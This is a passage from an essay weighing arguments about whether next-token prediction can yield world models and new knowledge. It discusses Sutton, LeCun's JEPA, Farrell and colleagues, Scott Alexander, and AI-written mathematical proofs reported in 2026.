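Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning, thinks language models are the wrong starting point. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says that having a goal is the essence of intelligence and that next-token prediction isn't one: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." He argues that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so nothing in pretraining could count as knowledge. He also argues that language models aren't models of the world, because they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen.

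The first step of the argument is sound, since a model in pretraining has no influence over its text. The rest is less convincing. Pretraining does have a right answer for each prediction, the token that came next. That answer is a fact about a text, but what people write often depends on what happened. To predict the results section of a lab report, for example, a model has to predict how the experiment turned out, as far as the earlier pages allow.

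Patel objected that a model can describe how a user is likely to respond. Sutton answered that it can, but that it won't be surprised if the user does something else, because nothing in it will change. Patel pointed out that models do change course within a conversation, for instance when an approach to a maths problem isn't working. Sutton doesn't count this as learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he says that once a model is in use, "the weights never change". He estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

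Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, says in the same interview that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, provided the model keeps learning afterwards, so this complaint isn't really about prediction from text. Continued learning is currently difficult because updating a network on one new example tends to damage what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton and Javed want to give every weight its own step size, so that most weights barely change, and to keep adding new units with random weights. In July 2026 they founded a company, Oak Lab, to try this, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). If they succeed, their argument would still allow such a network to learn a great deal by predicting text first.

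Sutton doubts that this works in practice. He grants that human knowledge and learning from experience needn't conflict, but says that researchers who begin with human knowledge get attached to it and lose to methods that make better use of computing power. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) forecasts that agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from experience. Physics World reports that David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, has compared current training to cramming for an exam and learning from experience to a baby exploring its world.

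Silver and Sutton's leading example, AlphaProof, supports both sides. They date the era of experience to its appearance in 2024, according to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*. AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by practising with a program that checks proofs. But it started with about 100,000 proofs from human mathematicians before generating 100 million more itself. Reinforcement learning needs some first successes, and human knowledge is the obvious way to get them.

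Wen (2025) argues in *The Missing Reward* that learning from experience replaces the work of collecting data with the work of designing rewards, because somebody has to decide what the agents' rewards are. Wen's solution is active inference, but the preferences in an agent's model also have to come from somewhere, so the difficulty remains.

According to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, Sutton said at a conference in July 2026 that a model of the world must be able to answer questions like "If I take this job, will I be happy?" This is an odd example for his case, because people have written a great deal about jobs they regretted, and few of them would know how to simulate one. But their writing can't include how this particular job will suit this particular person, and Sutton is right that somebody has to try the job to find out.

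Javed also says that no AI system has learned a model and then planned with it, though he expects somebody to find a counterexample. MuZero, a DeepMind program published in 2020, did so in chess, Go and Atari games. His narrower claim is harder to refute. Existing systems, he says, learn to predict the next moment, whereas people plan in larger steps they worked out for themselves, such as taking a flight to another city.

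### Predicting representations instead of tokens

Yann LeCun, whose argument about compounding errors came up earlier, also thinks that models need to learn about the world by some other route, but he keeps prediction. His proposal is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. Triggs (2026), in *What if the next AI breakthrough isn't a better chatbot?*, explains the difference with a robot that reaches for a cup. The robot needs to know where the cup is and how it will move, but not what every reflection on it will look like. A JEPA model therefore converts what it observes into a representation, and predicts the representation of what comes next:

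loss = distance between the predicted representation and the actual one

Suppose a cup in an image could be in any of eight places, which is 3 bits of information, and the reflections are 1,000 bits of pure noise. A model that predicts the whole image can't get its loss below 1,000 bits, and knowing where the cup is lowers the loss by only 3 bits. A model of limited size might therefore use much of its capacity on the reflections. A model that predicts a representation of the image instead can ignore the reflections. But it can also ignore everything else, because a network that represents every scene identically has a loss of zero, so developers have to add something that prevents this collapse.

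According to Triggs, Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC completed 65–80% of laboratory tasks in which a robot had to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. The model had first learned from robot videos. This shows that the method works, but a fair comparison with token-based models would need one trained on the same data and tested on the same robot.

LeCun's argument is strongest for video. Writers leave out details such as reflections, so most of what a language model has to predict is closer to what matters. His argument also conflicts with the other two. A JEPA model can learn most of what it knows by watching, which Pezzulo and colleagues consider insufficient. Sutton, in the talk that 胡 reports, says that treating world models as simulators of low-level physics is far too narrow.

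### Models as a cultural technology

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that people should see large models as a cultural and social technology, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, rather than as intelligent agents in the making. All of these let people use information that others have gathered. For instance, a market price reflects what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and people use it without asking whether the price itself understands anything.

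This describes pretraining well, and it explains why a model can be so well informed without having seen anything. But it implies a limit only if something that organises other people's knowledge can't also add to it, and universities do both. The description also fits an agent that runs its own tests less well than it fits a model that only answers from what it has read.

### What shaped a system and what it does

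In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander says that people who dismiss language models as "just" next-token predictors confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing arithmetic isn't thinking about either.

Alexander then refines the comparison, matching AI companies to evolution and next-token prediction to the brain's learning rule. Evolution couldn't fit everything a person needs to know into the genome, so it produced brains that learn, largely by predicting what they will sense next and adjusting when they are wrong. A child learns to add partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". In both brains and language models, this learning produces a model of the world and ways of thinking about it.

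He supports this with research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve in six dimensions, and compares that number with the length of the line by rotating the curve. The network is still predicting a token, but it does so by keeping count rather than by recalling which token usually follows the last one.

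This refutes the idea that a system trained to predict can contain only crude word statistics. It doesn't answer the octopus argument or the objection from Pezzulo and colleagues, which both concern what the training leaves out. Alexander allows that people and AI may differ because they learned to predict different things. These critics think that difference is the problem, but he leaves the difference between tokens and sensations to a later essay.

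The weakest point in the analogy is that animals choose much of what they sense. How much this matters depends on the data. Suppose a metal melts at some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether a sample melts at a given temperature. An experimenter who always tests the middle of the remaining range narrows that range to less than one degree in 10 tests. Someone who reads about tests at random temperatures needs about 2,000 of them to narrow the range to one degree on average. The reader can still reach the same precision, and language models read a great deal. But if the metal melts at 700 degrees and nobody has written about a test above 500, the reader can learn only that it melts above 500.

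Brains learn from more than prediction errors. Alexander puts survival and reproduction in evolution's outer loop, but animals also learn from hunger and pain within their own lifetimes. Sutton counts trial and error alongside prediction as a basic way that animals learn. The analogy with brains therefore suits a model trained with reinforcement learning better than a base model. Although it gives good reason to expect a system shaped by prediction to think, it gives no reason to expect that text alone can teach everything a body can.

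### What the proofs of 2026 settle

AI-written proofs have now tested the forecast that such systems can't discover anything new in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, and so presumably infeasible for large cases. According to Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s, as Aaronson reports in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026).

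These proofs can't have been copied from the training text, since nobody had written them before. They are also correct, because each has a version accepted by Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. A system built on a pretrained predictor can therefore produce new knowledge.

These results don't show that prediction alone is enough, because the systems had further training. For the same reason, they don't refute the forecast by Pezzulo and colleagues, which was about learning exclusively from human data. That forecast would also be hard to test on the same problems. A base model might assign a tiny probability to a correct proof of VP ≠ VNP, but finding it could take more samples than anyone could draw.

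The proofs don't refute Sutton's view either, because he had already made an exception for mathematics. When Patel mentioned that models had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics consists of working out the consequences of known rules, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. He said much the same in 2026. But this exception considerably narrows his original claim that language models only mimic people. In ARC-AGI-3, models have since learned the rules of unfamiliar games by acting in them, which is closer to what he asked for. However, their weights were fixed, and the games are far simpler than the physical world.

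### Which claims can a test settle?

| Claim | What would count against it | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems built on text prediction can't produce new knowledge | A new proof that a checker accepts | Refuted |
| Learning only from human text can't go beyond what people know | A discovery by a base model without further training | Open |
| A model with fixed weights can't learn from what happens to it | Mastery of an unfamiliar task through trial and error | Refuted for short games, open for months of work |
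| Predicting tokens is a poor way to learn physical skills | A token-based robot that does as well as a JEPA one with equal data | Open |

Claims about meaning don't belong in this table because test scores can't settle them. If understanding requires a body with something at stake, or a speaker's intent behind the words, then a model without them doesn't understand, however well it scores. Such claims can still be right, and they may bear on whether anything matters to the model itself.

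According to *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, theorists of embodied cognition long held that the linguistic competence of today's models was impossible without the perspective of a living being. They now have to accept either that language models have such a perspective or that the competence doesn't require one. The second answer preserves their theory of meaning, but they can no longer use it to predict what a model without a body will be unable to do with language.

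In 2020, Bender and Koller discussed models that were learning to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated sentences. They wrote that if these models became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion that a model can't learn meaning from text alone. They were prepared to infer instead that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.
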